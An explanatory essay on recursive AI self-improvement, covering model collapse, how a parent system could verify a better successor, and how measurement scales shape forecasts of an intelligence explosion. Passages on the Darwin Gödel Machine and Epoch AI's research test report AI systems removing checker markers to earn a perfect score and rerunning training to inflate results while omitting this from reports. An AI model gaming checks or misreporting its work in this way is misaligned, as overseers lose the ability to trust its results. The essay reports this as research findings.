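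Suppose one model writes text and a successor learns to predict it. The text's unpredictability sets a minimum for the successor's average loss, and training can only reduce the excess above that minimum. The excess reaches zero when the successor assigns the same probabilities as the original model, so training it to imitate does not reward it for becoming better than the original.

Copying from a limited sample is worse, because rare items disappear. A word that makes up 1 per cent of a model's text will be missing from a random sample of 100 words 37 per cent of the time. If the next model copies the sample's word frequencies exactly, a missing word never returns. Zenil measures diversity as the chance that two randomly chosen words differ. With samples of *N* words, each generation loses on average 1/*N* of this diversity. If a model starts with two equally common words and each sample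 has 100 words, the expected diversity falls from 0.5 to 0.18 after 100 generations and to 0.003 after 500.

Outside data can correct a model even if their share shrinks towards zero. Let α*ₜ* be the share of outside data in generation *t*, and suppose that each successor learns the mixture perfectly. The fraction of the original error that remains is

$$(1-\alpha_0)(1-\alpha_1)\cdots(1-\alpha_{t-1})$$

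If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, this fraction equals 1/(*t* + 1), so the error approaches zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the fraction never falls below 1/2. With limited samples, Zenil also requires the samples to grow fast enough for the outside data to outweigh the noise.

All these results assume that a successor only learns to match the text it receives. The loss of diversity also depends on each sample replacing all earlier data, so keeping the old data can prevent that loss. The formula for the loss describes copying frequencies, which is much simpler than training a neural network.

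A successor can outperform its predecessor if the predecessor's text is selected before training. Suppose a model answers 20 per cent of arithmetic questions correctly, and a calculator discards the wrong answers before the successor trains on the rest. A successor that matches the selected text perfectly will get every answer right, although its predecessor wrote all of them. The calculator can be a short program, so the improvement requires little extra complexity. Zenil exempts self-play for a similar reason, since the rules of chess determine who won, whatever the model predicted.

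Published experiments are consistent with this. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement is strongest where a formal check is available and weakest where a model relies on its own assessment. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that revise their own text usually stop improving after a few rounds. Zenil doubts that an intelligence explosion could rely on fixed checks like those in chess, because a system that improves across many fields would also have to improve how it judges success. This is a serious difficulty, but it is unrelated to a limit on complexity.

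### Where the argument holds

The impossibility argument fails when intelligence is measured by comparison with people. AlphaZero's training program had no record of human games, yet it produced a player stronger than any human. A closed program could not learn the dates in a history exam this way, but a language model already stores many such facts and could write a successor that uses them better.

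The argument is weaker still if intelligence is measured by efficiency, because a faster program for the same task need not be more complex. Hutter's algorithm, for example, looks for provably faster programs without any data about the world. But the gains may run out. Yampolskiy describes a program that speeds up other programs and is then applied to its own code. It might become 20 per cent faster the first time and 3 per cent faster the second, then soon stop improving.

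The answer depends on how prediction is measured. If a predictor's score is the largest *n* for which it learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, a closed program cannot write a successor that scores much higher than the program's own complexity. Further generations raise this limit only logarithmically.

On Hibbard's measure, by contrast, a closed program can start a line of successors that improves without limit. For example, a predictor whose code contains the number of the level it is meant to master can print a copy of itself with that number raised by one. Later generations learn every evader that earlier ones learned, and more. This works like de Blanc's machine, except that the model number now determines how much computing the predictor uses, which someone has to supply.

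If a closed program is at most *k* bits long, there is a limit to how high its successors can score on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence. There are only finitely many such programs, and together they can write only finitely many successors, so one of those successors has the highest score. That score is below AIXI's, but nobody can calculate it, and there is no reason to think that existing systems are close to it.

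Outside data matter most when the measure is loss on real text. A closed system can lower its loss by making better use of what it has stored, as the program with the Moon measurements did, but neither it nor its successor can remove the part of the loss that comes from facts they have never received, such as the names in next week's news.

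## Who can tell that a successor is better

A program that can write a more intelligent successor will probably also write many worse ones, so something has to tell them apart. Mahoney's second objection in 2008 was that the program cannot do this itself. If an examiner must know the right answers, an agent that can reliably test for greater intelligence can also pass the test, so it is already that intelligent.

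People have a similar problem judging intelligence above the human range. Members of the SL4 mailing list had suggested testing whether a system could win an election or make a hit film. Mahoney replied that these tests are judged by crowds of voters or filmgoers, who are collectively more intelligent than any one person. He asked how anyone could test for intelligence greater than that of humanity as a whole.

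The objection has some force. An agent with a perfect test for greater intelligence could test all possible programs in order of length until one passed, so in a sense it could already do whatever that program can do. But if the program is 1,000 bits long, the search could take more than 10³⁰⁰ tests. When time is limited, it is therefore much easier for an agent to recognise a more intelligent program than to do what that program does.

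### Armstrong's limited agents

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who later studied AI risk at Oxford, offered the list a simple model of self-improvement. Its agents started with an artificial limitation and improved by removing it. Another member objected that this broke Mahoney's rule against giving agents outside information, because the agents had to find out for themselves how to improve. Armstrong admitted the model was crude but pointed out that "figuring out for themselves" had no clear definition. He thought that approximate tests for above-human intelligence existed and that simple agents could improve themselves without evolution, but there was no evidence that a system at or above human level could do the same.

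Mahoney used the phrase to mean his rule that the parent alone must judge its offspring. He conceded that this might be impossible in practice, since events outside the parent's control could kill a child. Armstrong's model would count only if the limited agents could tell whether their offspring were free of the limitation. Even then, the agents could never exceed the level they had before someone added the limitation.

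A limited agent can sometimes meet Mahoney's condition. A chess program that looks two moves ahead can count how often it loses to a successor that looks four moves ahead, even though it can't follow the successor's plans.

### Problems that are easier to check than to solve

The main reply to the testing objection is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. To find a factor of 9,797, someone could divide it by each prime in turn and would succeed on the 25th, 97. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 97 × 101 = 9,797. The difference grows quickly with the size of the numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-digit primes by the method taught in school takes about a million single-digit multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Recovering the primes from their product by trying every smaller prime would take more than 10⁹⁹⁰ divisions. Faster methods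 exist, but no published one is practical for numbers this large on today's computers.

A parent that is good at multiplying can therefore test a successor at factoring. It picks two large primes at random, multiplies them and checks whether the successor can recover them. If the successor can factor 200-digit numbers and the parent can factor only 100-digit ones, the parent can verify that the successor is better at this task without understanding its method.

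Mahoney considered this reply. His other examples included proving theorems, which a computer can check, and finding a smaller program that prints a particular snapshot of Wikipedia. But he objected that nobody has proved such problems are hard. People believe factoring is hard because many have tried and failed to break the codes that depend on it, so a system that succeeds has shown only that it is slightly more intelligent than those people. A type of problem that is hard in general can also include easy cases. Finding some numbers in a list that add up to zero can be very difficult, but it is easy if the list starts with −1, 1, 2, 3. Mahoney concluded that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

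Factoring seems to be a counterexample, because an examiner can multiply two primes and ask for the factors without being able to factor the product. Comparing a parent with its successor this way doesn't require a proof that factoring is hard. Mahoney is right that proofs of difficulty are scarce, and even the limit that OpenAI proved for the Fourier transform applies only to linear circuits. But if the successor solves problems that the parent cannot, it is better at them, even if an easier method exists that neither has found. A more serious weakness of the test is that a successor with a new trick for factoring may be no better at anything else.

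### Smith's definition

The mathematician Warren D. Smith had already based a general definition of intelligence on problems whose answers are easy to check. *Mathematical definition of "intelligence" (abbreviated version)* (Smith, 2006) describes a test that consists of two programs, a problem generator and a solution checker.

1. The generator uses random bits to produce a problem and some secret data. The entity under test sees only the problem.
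2. The entity sends an answer to the checker, which gives it a score based on the problem, the secret data and the answer. The entity may try as many answers as it likes.
3. When the entity asks for the next problem, the score of its final answer is added to its total.

In a factoring test, the problem might be 9,797, the secret data 97 and 101, and the score 1 for either prime and 0 for anything else. If the entity has completed *K* problems by time *T*, its total is

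$$\text{score}(T)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}S_k$$

where *Sₖ* is its score on problem *k*. Both programs must run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of their input. Every pair of such programs is a different test. One entity is more intelligent than another if, in the long run, it does at least as well on every test under consideration and better on some. Like the activity-by-activity comparison, this leaves many pairs unranked.

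Smith requires answers to be quick to check because otherwise an examiner might be unable to calculate the scores or justify them to a sceptic. He thinks this excludes little that matters. One question that fits his format is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem when he wrote, in under 200 pages. If a system answered all such questions as well as any efficient program could, it would be a better mathematician than any human. The longer version of his paper, *Mathematical definition of "intelligence" (and consequences)*, criticises the Turing test because it requires intelligent judges and cannot rank two machines.

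Smith also proves that, in the long run, one program can match any efficient rival on every such test, so no efficient successor could score higher. The program keeps a growing list of candidate programs, tries them on past problems and answers new problems with whichever has the best record. Its code is short, but it would be useless in practice because the time it needs to find a good candidate grows exponentially with the candidate's length, as in Levin's search. A useful version of Smith's test therefore needs a time limit. Smith proposed an annual contest for people and machines, modelled on computer chess tournaments.

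### Proof and the Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, described a self-improving program in 2003 that relies on formal proof. His Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile. People first give it axioms that describe its hardware, its code and its environment, along with a utility function, which specifies what it should maximise. One part of the program acts in the environment while another works through possible proofs. The machine rewrites itself when it proves a statement of the form

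$$E[u\mid\text{rewrite now}]>E[u\mid\text{keep searching}]$$

Here *E*[*u*] is the expected utility over the rest of the machine's life. The right-hand side includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof must also show that waiting is not worthwhile.

This design answers the testing objection in principle. A simple program can check a proof line by line, so the parent doesn't have to be as intelligent as the successor it approves. Useful proofs are hard to find, though. It may be possible to prove that a new sorting routine gives the same results as the old one in fewer steps, but much harder to prove that a neural network with different weights will write better software for next year's customers. That proof would need axioms about what customers will want and an analysis of how billions of weights respond to requests nobody has made yet. If the axioms are wrong, the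 machine could prove that a harmful change is beneficial.

One of the logical obstacles that Yampolskiy describes in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* is Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour, such as acting very intelligently. This is a problem for an AI system that tests arbitrary programs as possible successors, but the system can avoid it by designing a successor whose behaviour is easier to analyse.

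Löb's theorem is harder to avoid. It implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. A successor will base its own changes on proofs, so a parent that wants to approve those changes in advance has to trust the successor's proofs. If both use the same axioms, the parent would have to prove that its own axioms are trustworthy. It could instead give the successor weaker axioms and prove that those are trustworthy, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

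Yampolskiy also mentions the procrastination paradox, in which a system never makes a change because making it later always seems just as good. In the Gödel machine, the two sides of the inequality would then be equal, so the machine would keep searching.

### Contests between parent and successor

A contest can show that a successor is better without a theory of why. Mahoney imagined an agent that makes a randomly altered copy of itself and plays chess against it, under an agreement that the loser will be killed. After many generations, the survivor should play very well. However, a random change might produce a copy that ignores the agreement and kills its opponent after losing its queen. Improvement at chess also ends once both agents play perfectly.

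Mahoney also proposed letting the agents invent their own problems, if the answers are easy to check. He suspected that this would fail because a randomly altered child is usually less intelligent than its parent, and the contest would not detect the difference reliably enough to compensate. More rounds can make the contest reliable enough. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, tested each new version of its network in 400 games of Go against the best version so far, and replaced the best version only if the new one won more than 55 per cent of the games. The following probabilities assume that the games are independent.

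| New version's true chance of winning a game | Chance that it takes over |
|---|---|
| 45% | less than 0.01% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 55% | 48% |
| 60% | 98% |

The test almost never accepts a clearly worse version, but it often rejects a slightly better one. Detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many games.

Playing more games against the parent cannot show that a successor is better if the successor has learned to beat only that parent. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program eventually beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games, but human amateurs could beat it. If KataGo had been its parent, a contest between the two would have selected a much weaker player. Testing the successor against many different opponents reduces this risk.

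When agents set problems for each other, the result can depend mostly on the type of problem. If each asks the other to factor a product of two very large primes, both will fail, however much they differ in intelligence. The contest separates them only if the numbers are small enough for one agent to factor but too large for the other.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Most changes to an AI system have no proof that they help, and most of its tasks don't produce a winner and a loser. In May 2025 Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with programming tests. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the software that lets it read and edit files. The agent examines records of its failures, proposes a change to its own software and writes a new version. The new agent attempts a set of programming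 tasks, and the system adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. The system then picks agents from the archive to produce the next versions, favoring those that have high scores and have produced few versions so far. The language model stays the same throughout.

| Benchmark | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (problems from real software projects) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
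| Polyglot (tasks in several programming languages) | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The improvements included better file-editing tools and a way to compare several attempted solutions. They also helped when Zhang and colleagues used a different language model, so the agents had not just adapted to one model.

These scores measure how well an agent programs, which isn't necessarily how well it improves agents. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent from its "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes. To compare two improvers, a researcher could give both the same starting agent. If ten attempts by the old improver raise the agent's score from 20 to 25 per cent, and ten by the new one raise it to 30, the new improver is better, at least for that agent. In a related comparison, Zhang and colleagues kept the first agent's method of making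 changes fixed. That version made less progress than the full system, which suggests that the later agents were also better at modifying agents.

A fixed benchmark misses whatever its tasks don't cover. Yampolskiy warns that bugs which don't affect performance are hard to detect and may accumulate over generations until they cause a serious failure.

A successor can also raise its score by interfering with the test. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. Their checking program relied on markers in the agent's records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions not to change them.

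### Text that did not exist yet

Benchmark answers can leak into training data. To avoid this, an examiner could freeze the parent and the successor on the same day, wait a month, and then measure both models' loss on text that people wrote during that month, which neither model could have trained on. In Smith's terms, the text so far is the problem and the next word is the secret data.

The successor might still do better only because its training data are more recent. Suppose one token in 500, such as the name of a new minister, depends on events that only the successor has read about. If the successor gives those tokens a probability of 50 per cent and the parent gives them 1 per cent, the successor's average loss will be about 0.008 lower. That is more than a quarter of the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on OpenAI's code. Training both models on data up to the same date would make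 the comparison fairer.

The examiner also has to exclude text that either model wrote. As explained earlier, a successor can at best match its parent's average loss on text the parent wrote, however intelligent the successor is. Excluding this text matters more as AI systems write more of the internet's text.

Even with suitable text, the result compares only the models' predictions. It leaves out most of what post-training adds, and a developer who wants a high loss can easily produce one.

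### When people choose the test

People set the standard in all four cases. They write the Gödel machine's utility function, choose the game, select the benchmark and decide which texts to use. A parent system could still check the proof, count the wins or calculate the loss by itself, but it would not have sole authority over its offspring under Mahoney's rule, because people decided what counts as better.

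Under Chen and colleagues' broader definition, a system improves itself if it helps to produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, where "better" always depends on some evaluator. They call the process bounded self-refinement if the evaluator is fixed and external. If the system also changes the criteria or methods of improvement, without a fixed outside standard, they call it open-ended recursive self-improvement. Nearly all the papers they surveyed study the bounded kind. The Darwin Gödel Machine is also bounded, because its agents rewrote their own software but people chose the tasks.

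The broader definition seems more useful. Scientists improve their theories by testing them in experiments whose results they do not control, and they still get credit for the improvements. Good's argument also requires only that each machine be better than the last, regardless of who chose the test. However, a fixed test can provide evidence of improvement only in the abilities it measures.

If the system can choose its own test, however, a successor that changes both itself and the test may score higher only because the test has become easier. Yampolskiy describes a similar concern raised by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. The parts of a system that direct its self-improvement have no higher part to evaluate them, so it is unclear how the system could tell whether a change to them was good.

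### How well AI systems judge their own research

Language models are often poor judges of their own work. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine models revised literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. They corrected errors in meaning less reliably, and made the text more like what the revising model would have written.

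In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could carry out a whole research project. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours, and no internet access, to invent a better post-training method. Epoch AI compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recently published method developed by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method.

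GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. A more generous assessment put the figure at 35 per cent, but did not correct for its method making training much slower. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and reported the better scores. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 20 runs will be about 1.9 points above the average, so even a useless method will appear to work. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its extra runs in its report at all. Both models also made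 their methods sound more original than they were.

Owen and Bye could not determine whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, a parent that relied on such reports could easily adopt a successor that was no better than itself. The models had an objective numerical score, but someone also had to control how many attempts they made and check what they left out of their reports.

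Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by recreating part of the method. It searched the provided code for the method's abbreviation but did not mention the method in its report. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and stopped after several experiments gave poor results. Claude Fable 5 could not match the original result even when Epoch AI gave it the paper.

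This is strong evidence that these models could not reliably carry out such a project alone, but weaker evidence about how they compare with human researchers. The human method was a published success, and many researchers with the same computing budget would also have failed to find something as good. Epoch AI has so far used only one human discovery for comparison and plans to repeat the test with others.

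### Why research ability is getting harder to measure

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that AI abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Models now usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, so those tasks provide less information about further progress. METR has responded by adding longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

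Testing models on longer tasks is expensive because METR compares the models with people who have done the same work. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. In 2024, many academics were shocked that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had cost about a hundred thousand dollars. In April 2026, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that "the most famous chart in AI" might soon be obsolete.

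Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so METR's staff had to score some of them. In one, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, which is close to what a parent would have to do to judge its successors without human help. The staff found none of the designs useful. This suggests that current models still depend on people to design good tests, although Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. If models become better than the staff at designing evaluations, the staff may find it harder to recognise a good design.

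Current training methods may improve models more on tasks that are easy to check than on other tasks. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A successor could therefore do much better than its parent on every automatic test and still be no better at deciding what to study.

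Chen and colleagues divide that decision into two problems, checking whether a research project succeeded and choosing which questions deserve an evaluation at all. Better evaluators could help with the first but wouldn't solve the second. The results may also arrive too late to be useful. If a research direction takes two years to show its value, developers will probably have gone through several successors to the system that chose it before they know whether the choice was good.

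## How the choice of scale decides whether progress looks explosive

People who agree that each new AI model is better than the last may still disagree about whether progress is speeding up. Progress is speeding up if recent gains are larger than earlier gains made in the same amount of time. Checking this requires comparing the sizes of the gains as well as ranking the models, and those sizes depend on the scale used to measure them.

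### Five models on three scales

Suppose a company releases five models, six months apart. The first can complete tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and each later model can complete tasks twice as long as the previous model could. Suppose also that a model that can complete *h*-hour tasks has a loss of 0.6 + 0.4/*h*. These numbers are invented.

| Model | Month | Task length | log₂ of task length | Loss |
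|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 hours | 1 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 hours | 2 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 18 | 8 hours | 3 | 0.650 |
| 5 | 24 | 16 hours | 4 | 0.625 |

Task length rises by 1 hour, then 2, 4 and 8, so its chart curves upwards. Its logarithm rises by 1 each time, which makes a straight line. Loss falls by 0.2, then 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, and flattens out just above 0.6. Someone who saw only one of these charts would conclude that progress was accelerating, steady or nearly over, depending on the chart, although anyone who knows the formulas can calculate each column from either of the others.

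Real measures differ more than this, because they don't always rank models in the same order. For example, OpenAI's o3 scores higher than GPT-4.5 on a capability index but does not have a lower pretraining loss.

Acceleration can be hard to see even on a single scale. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd plots the revenue of leading AI companies on a logarithmic chart, where it looks like a straight line even though its slope rose by almost 80 per cent between 2024 and 2026. Revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in 2026. The acceleration is partly due to a change in the companies' shares of the total. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the growth rate of their combined revenue rises as Anthropic's share increases, even if neither company's own growth rate changes.

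### Turning an explosion into a straight line

Some forecasts go beyond acceleration and predict a singularity, which Hutter defines as an infinite change in an observable quantity within a finite time. A simple equation with this property makes the growth of intelligence *I* proportional to its square:

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=I^2,\qquad I(0)=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad I(t)=\frac{1}{1-t}$$

If *t* is in years, *I* reaches 2 after six months, 4 after nine months and 100 after 361 days. It passes every finite value before the year is over.

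Now measure the same system by *J* = 1 − 1/*I*. Whenever *I* goes up, so does *J*, and both scales rank any two systems the same way. But the growth of *J* is

$$\frac{dJ}{dt}=\frac{1}{I^2}\cdot\frac{dI}{dt}=1$$

So *J* equals *t*, a straight line from 0 to 1 over the year. Only a scale with a maximum value can remove the infinity, so taking the logarithm of *I* would not work. The logarithm also goes to infinity by the end of the year, only more slowly.

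Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to turn such equations into a practical test. They prove that if capability always grows at a rate of at least *aI*ᵖ, with *p* greater than 1, it becomes infinite no later than

$$T=\frac{I(0)^{1-p}}{a(p-1)}$$

Jafari and colleagues propose to estimate *p* from records of real progress. But *p* depends on the scale, and in the example above it is 2 on the first scale and 0 on the second, so they fix the scale by convention. They divide a system's loss on each benchmark by the lowest possible loss, take the geometric mean of these ratios, and count one unit of capability each time the mean falls by a factor of *e*.

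Under this convention, capability cannot become infinite, because loss cannot fall below its lowest possible value. A system whose loss starts at twice the minimum can gain at most ln 2, or about 0.69 units. The scale does allow infinitely fast growth at a finite level, which they also count as a singularity. They list the choice of metric among the framework's limitations.

Rescaling scores without changing the order of systems doesn't change dates or real-world results. A system that proved a theorem on day 361 did so whether its score was 100 or 0.99. Nor does it change how two developers' speeds compare over the same range of ability. If one company took six months to get from the level of model 2 to the level of model 3 and another took a year, the first was twice as fast on every such scale. But rescaling can change which of two jumps looks bigger and whether progress appears to be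 accelerating, and it can make "twice as intelligent" describe almost any gap between two systems.

Part of a prediction of an explosion can hold whichever scale we use. If there is an endless list of problems, each requiring a higher *I* than the last, the equation implies that the system will solve all of them within a year, whether we measure it by *I* or *J*. But if the hardest problem anyone cares about requires an *I* of 50, the system solves it after 358 days, and the climb to infinity in the last week makes no difference to anybody. A forecaster can avoid the ambiguity by naming the problems and the dates by which the system will solve them.

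### The proportionality thesis

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers assumed that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He called this the proportionality thesis. If each system can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence more than doubles in eight generations and keeps growing.

Chalmers considered how the thesis might fail. A 10 per cent gain might allow a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. A series of systems starting at 1 would then reach 1.1, 1.155 and 1.184, but never exceed about 1.214.

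Percentages like these require a scale with even spacing and a true zero. The Celsius scale has even spacing, but its zero is just the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. Similarly, a rise in score from 100 to 110 is a gain of 10 per cent, but subtracting 50 from every score makes it a rise from 50 to 60, a gain of 20 per cent. The scale that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks has no true zero, so percentage gains on it have no meaning.

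Chalmers's earlier step, in which every system exceeds its creator by at least a margin δ, requires only that the scale be evenly spaced, so that δ is the same amount of intelligence at every point. Most rescalings do not preserve even spacing. For example, the five invented models make equal gains on only one of the three scales, the logarithmic one.

The sceptic who expects diminishing returns has the same difficulty. If we give each system in the line that never gets past 1.214 a new score, equal to 1 divided by its distance from that limit, the scores are about 4.7, 8.8, 17, 34 and 66, nearly doubling with each generation. Both scales are arithmetically valid. To argue that returns diminish, the sceptic has to give a reason for preferring the original scale, such as evidence that later systems add little to what people can do with them.

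### Hutter on speed and its observers

Hutter's 2012 paper asks what exactly explodes in an intelligence explosion. It starts from an argument of Solomonoff's about computer speed. Suppose that speed doubles every two years, and that AI systems as able as people take over the design work. They still need two years of their own working time for each doubling. But after the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the second takes one calendar year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The total is

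$$2+1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=4\text{ years}$$

Speed continues to double every two years forever when measured by the designers' own clock, but it becomes infinite in four calendar years. Whether progress looks explosive therefore depends on how time is measured, as well as on the scale used for intelligence.

Hutter argues that members of a simulated society would notice no change if their whole world sped up together. If they could see outside, they would see the external universe slow down and finally stop. Outsiders would see the society speed up until they could no longer follow it. They might not recognise it as intelligent, because a society short of memory would compress its data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. In that case, neither group would witness an intelligence explosion, although computing speed had exploded.

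If only the minds speed up, they get more time to think about each observation, which should improve their decisions, but less new information for each hour of thought. Hutter suspects there may be a limit to what thinking can achieve with limited information.

Hutter also asks whether intelligence has a maximum. It clearly does in noughts and crosses, since no player can improve on perfect play. In chess, perfect play exists in theory but is out of reach in practice. Suppose a perfect program scores 1 and the best real program at time *t* scores *t*, so that its score rises steadily towards 1. If we replace each score *I* with 1/(1 − *I*), the best program's score goes to infinity over the same period. Hutter prefers the original scale, because a gain of 0.001 is a small improvement anywhere on it.

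The universal intelligence measure also has a maximum, the score of AIXI, so at face value it rules out an unlimited explosion. But Hutter hesitates to conclude that gains near this maximum would be unimportant. In a society of systems close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide which survived, much as fractions of a second decide a race. If so, the scale that goes to infinity might be a better guide to the consequences. He doubts that people are already near the maximum, but says he can't rule it out.

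### Returns on reinvested work

In the 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky proposed studying "returns on cognitive reinvestment" instead of amounts of intelligence. These returns are the additional mental work a system gains by using its mental work to improve itself. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on how many further fissions each fission causes.

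Suppose each hour of work reinvested yields *k* more hours. If an improvement frees 100 hours and *k* is 0.5, reinvesting those hours yields 50 more, then 25, and so on, and the total approaches 200 hours. If *k* is 0.9, the total approaches 1,000 hours. If *k* stays at 1 or above, the total grows without limit.

This approach is appealing because *k* compares amounts of work, so it is the same whether work is counted in hours or days, and it doesn't require a measure of the system's intelligence. But an hour of a better system's work may be worth more than an hour of its predecessor's. If the predecessor would need three hours to do what the better system does in one, each hour of the better system's work can be counted as three of the predecessor's. When the predecessor could never do the job, there is no way to convert between their hours, and *k* has no definite value.

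Yudkowsky looked for evidence in human evolution. Over several million years, our ancestors' brains grew to more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and he saw no sign that each further gain required much stronger natural selection. This is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns, but it is indirect evidence about reinvestment, because natural selection did not become more effective at improving brains as the brains improved.

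### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Writers who claim that recursive self-improvement has begun often mean different things. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham report that everyone uses the term for a process in which a model's capabilities feed back into further improvement, but that people disagree on how much feedback is needed. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk count any feedback, so AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent saving in Gemini's training time qualifies under their definition. Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, while Favaro and Clark reserve it for fully autonomous growth.

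The same company can meet one of these definitions and fail another. A fully autonomous laboratory could still slow down as good ideas became harder to find, while one that still employed human researchers could grow faster than exponentially. Whether Lambert's condition is met also depends on the scale, because the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity grows linearly.

Whitfill and Cunningham avoid the term in their technical work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which they wrote with seven other economists, instead studies "self-sustaining acceleration". This occurs when AI systems are enough to speed up progress even if outside inputs, such as human labour or computing for training, do not grow.

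Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which goes up as the computing needed to reach a given capability goes down. The computing needed to reach the loss of GPT-2, for example, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. Let *Ȧ* be the rate at which researchers improve *A*, and *C* the capability of the resulting models. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

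$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in the second. The first term is the direct effect of past progress, which can make new ideas easier or harder to find. The product captures the loop in which better algorithms make better models, and those models find better algorithms.

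Suppose the first term is 0.6, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.6 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up research by 0.5 per cent. The total is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so progress slows unless outside inputs grow. If the same gain in capability sped up research by 0.8 per cent instead, the total would be 1.08 and progress would accelerate by itself.

The result doesn't depend on the scale for capability, which is an advantage over arguments like Chalmers's. If we used *C*² instead of *C*, the effect of efficiency on capability would double to 1.2 and the effect of capability on research would halve to 0.25, so their product would still be 0.3. The result does depend on how the economists measure *A*, but ratios of computing have a natural meaning, and treating constant percentage growth as steady progress is a reasonable convention.

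Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports from AI engineers suggest a gain of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9 per cent compounds to a 2.4-fold increase and 15 per cent to a fourfold one. On these figures, acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, but the researchers also found evidence that the gain per point had been increasing. They warn that models may improve at AI research without improving as much at other valuable work.

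### Measuring capability by the cost of research

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) measures research capability by the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard, at fixed prices. The score is the weighted average of the logarithms of the factors by which costs fall. If one task falls from $1,000 to $100 and another from $1,000 to $500, with equal weights, the score rises by (ln 10 + ln 2)/2, or about 1.5. Burtsev says this is "not a universal scalar measure of intelligence". It applies only to the chosen tasks and, like other efficiency measures, only to those that earlier systems could also complete.

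The model then compares feedback with the growing difficulty of research:

$$R=\frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here *a* is how much a small gain in capability could raise future research productivity, χ is the fraction of that effect that survives testing, review and integration into the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if *R* is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. For example, if *a* = 0.9, χ = 2/3 and σ = 1.2, then *R* is 0.5.

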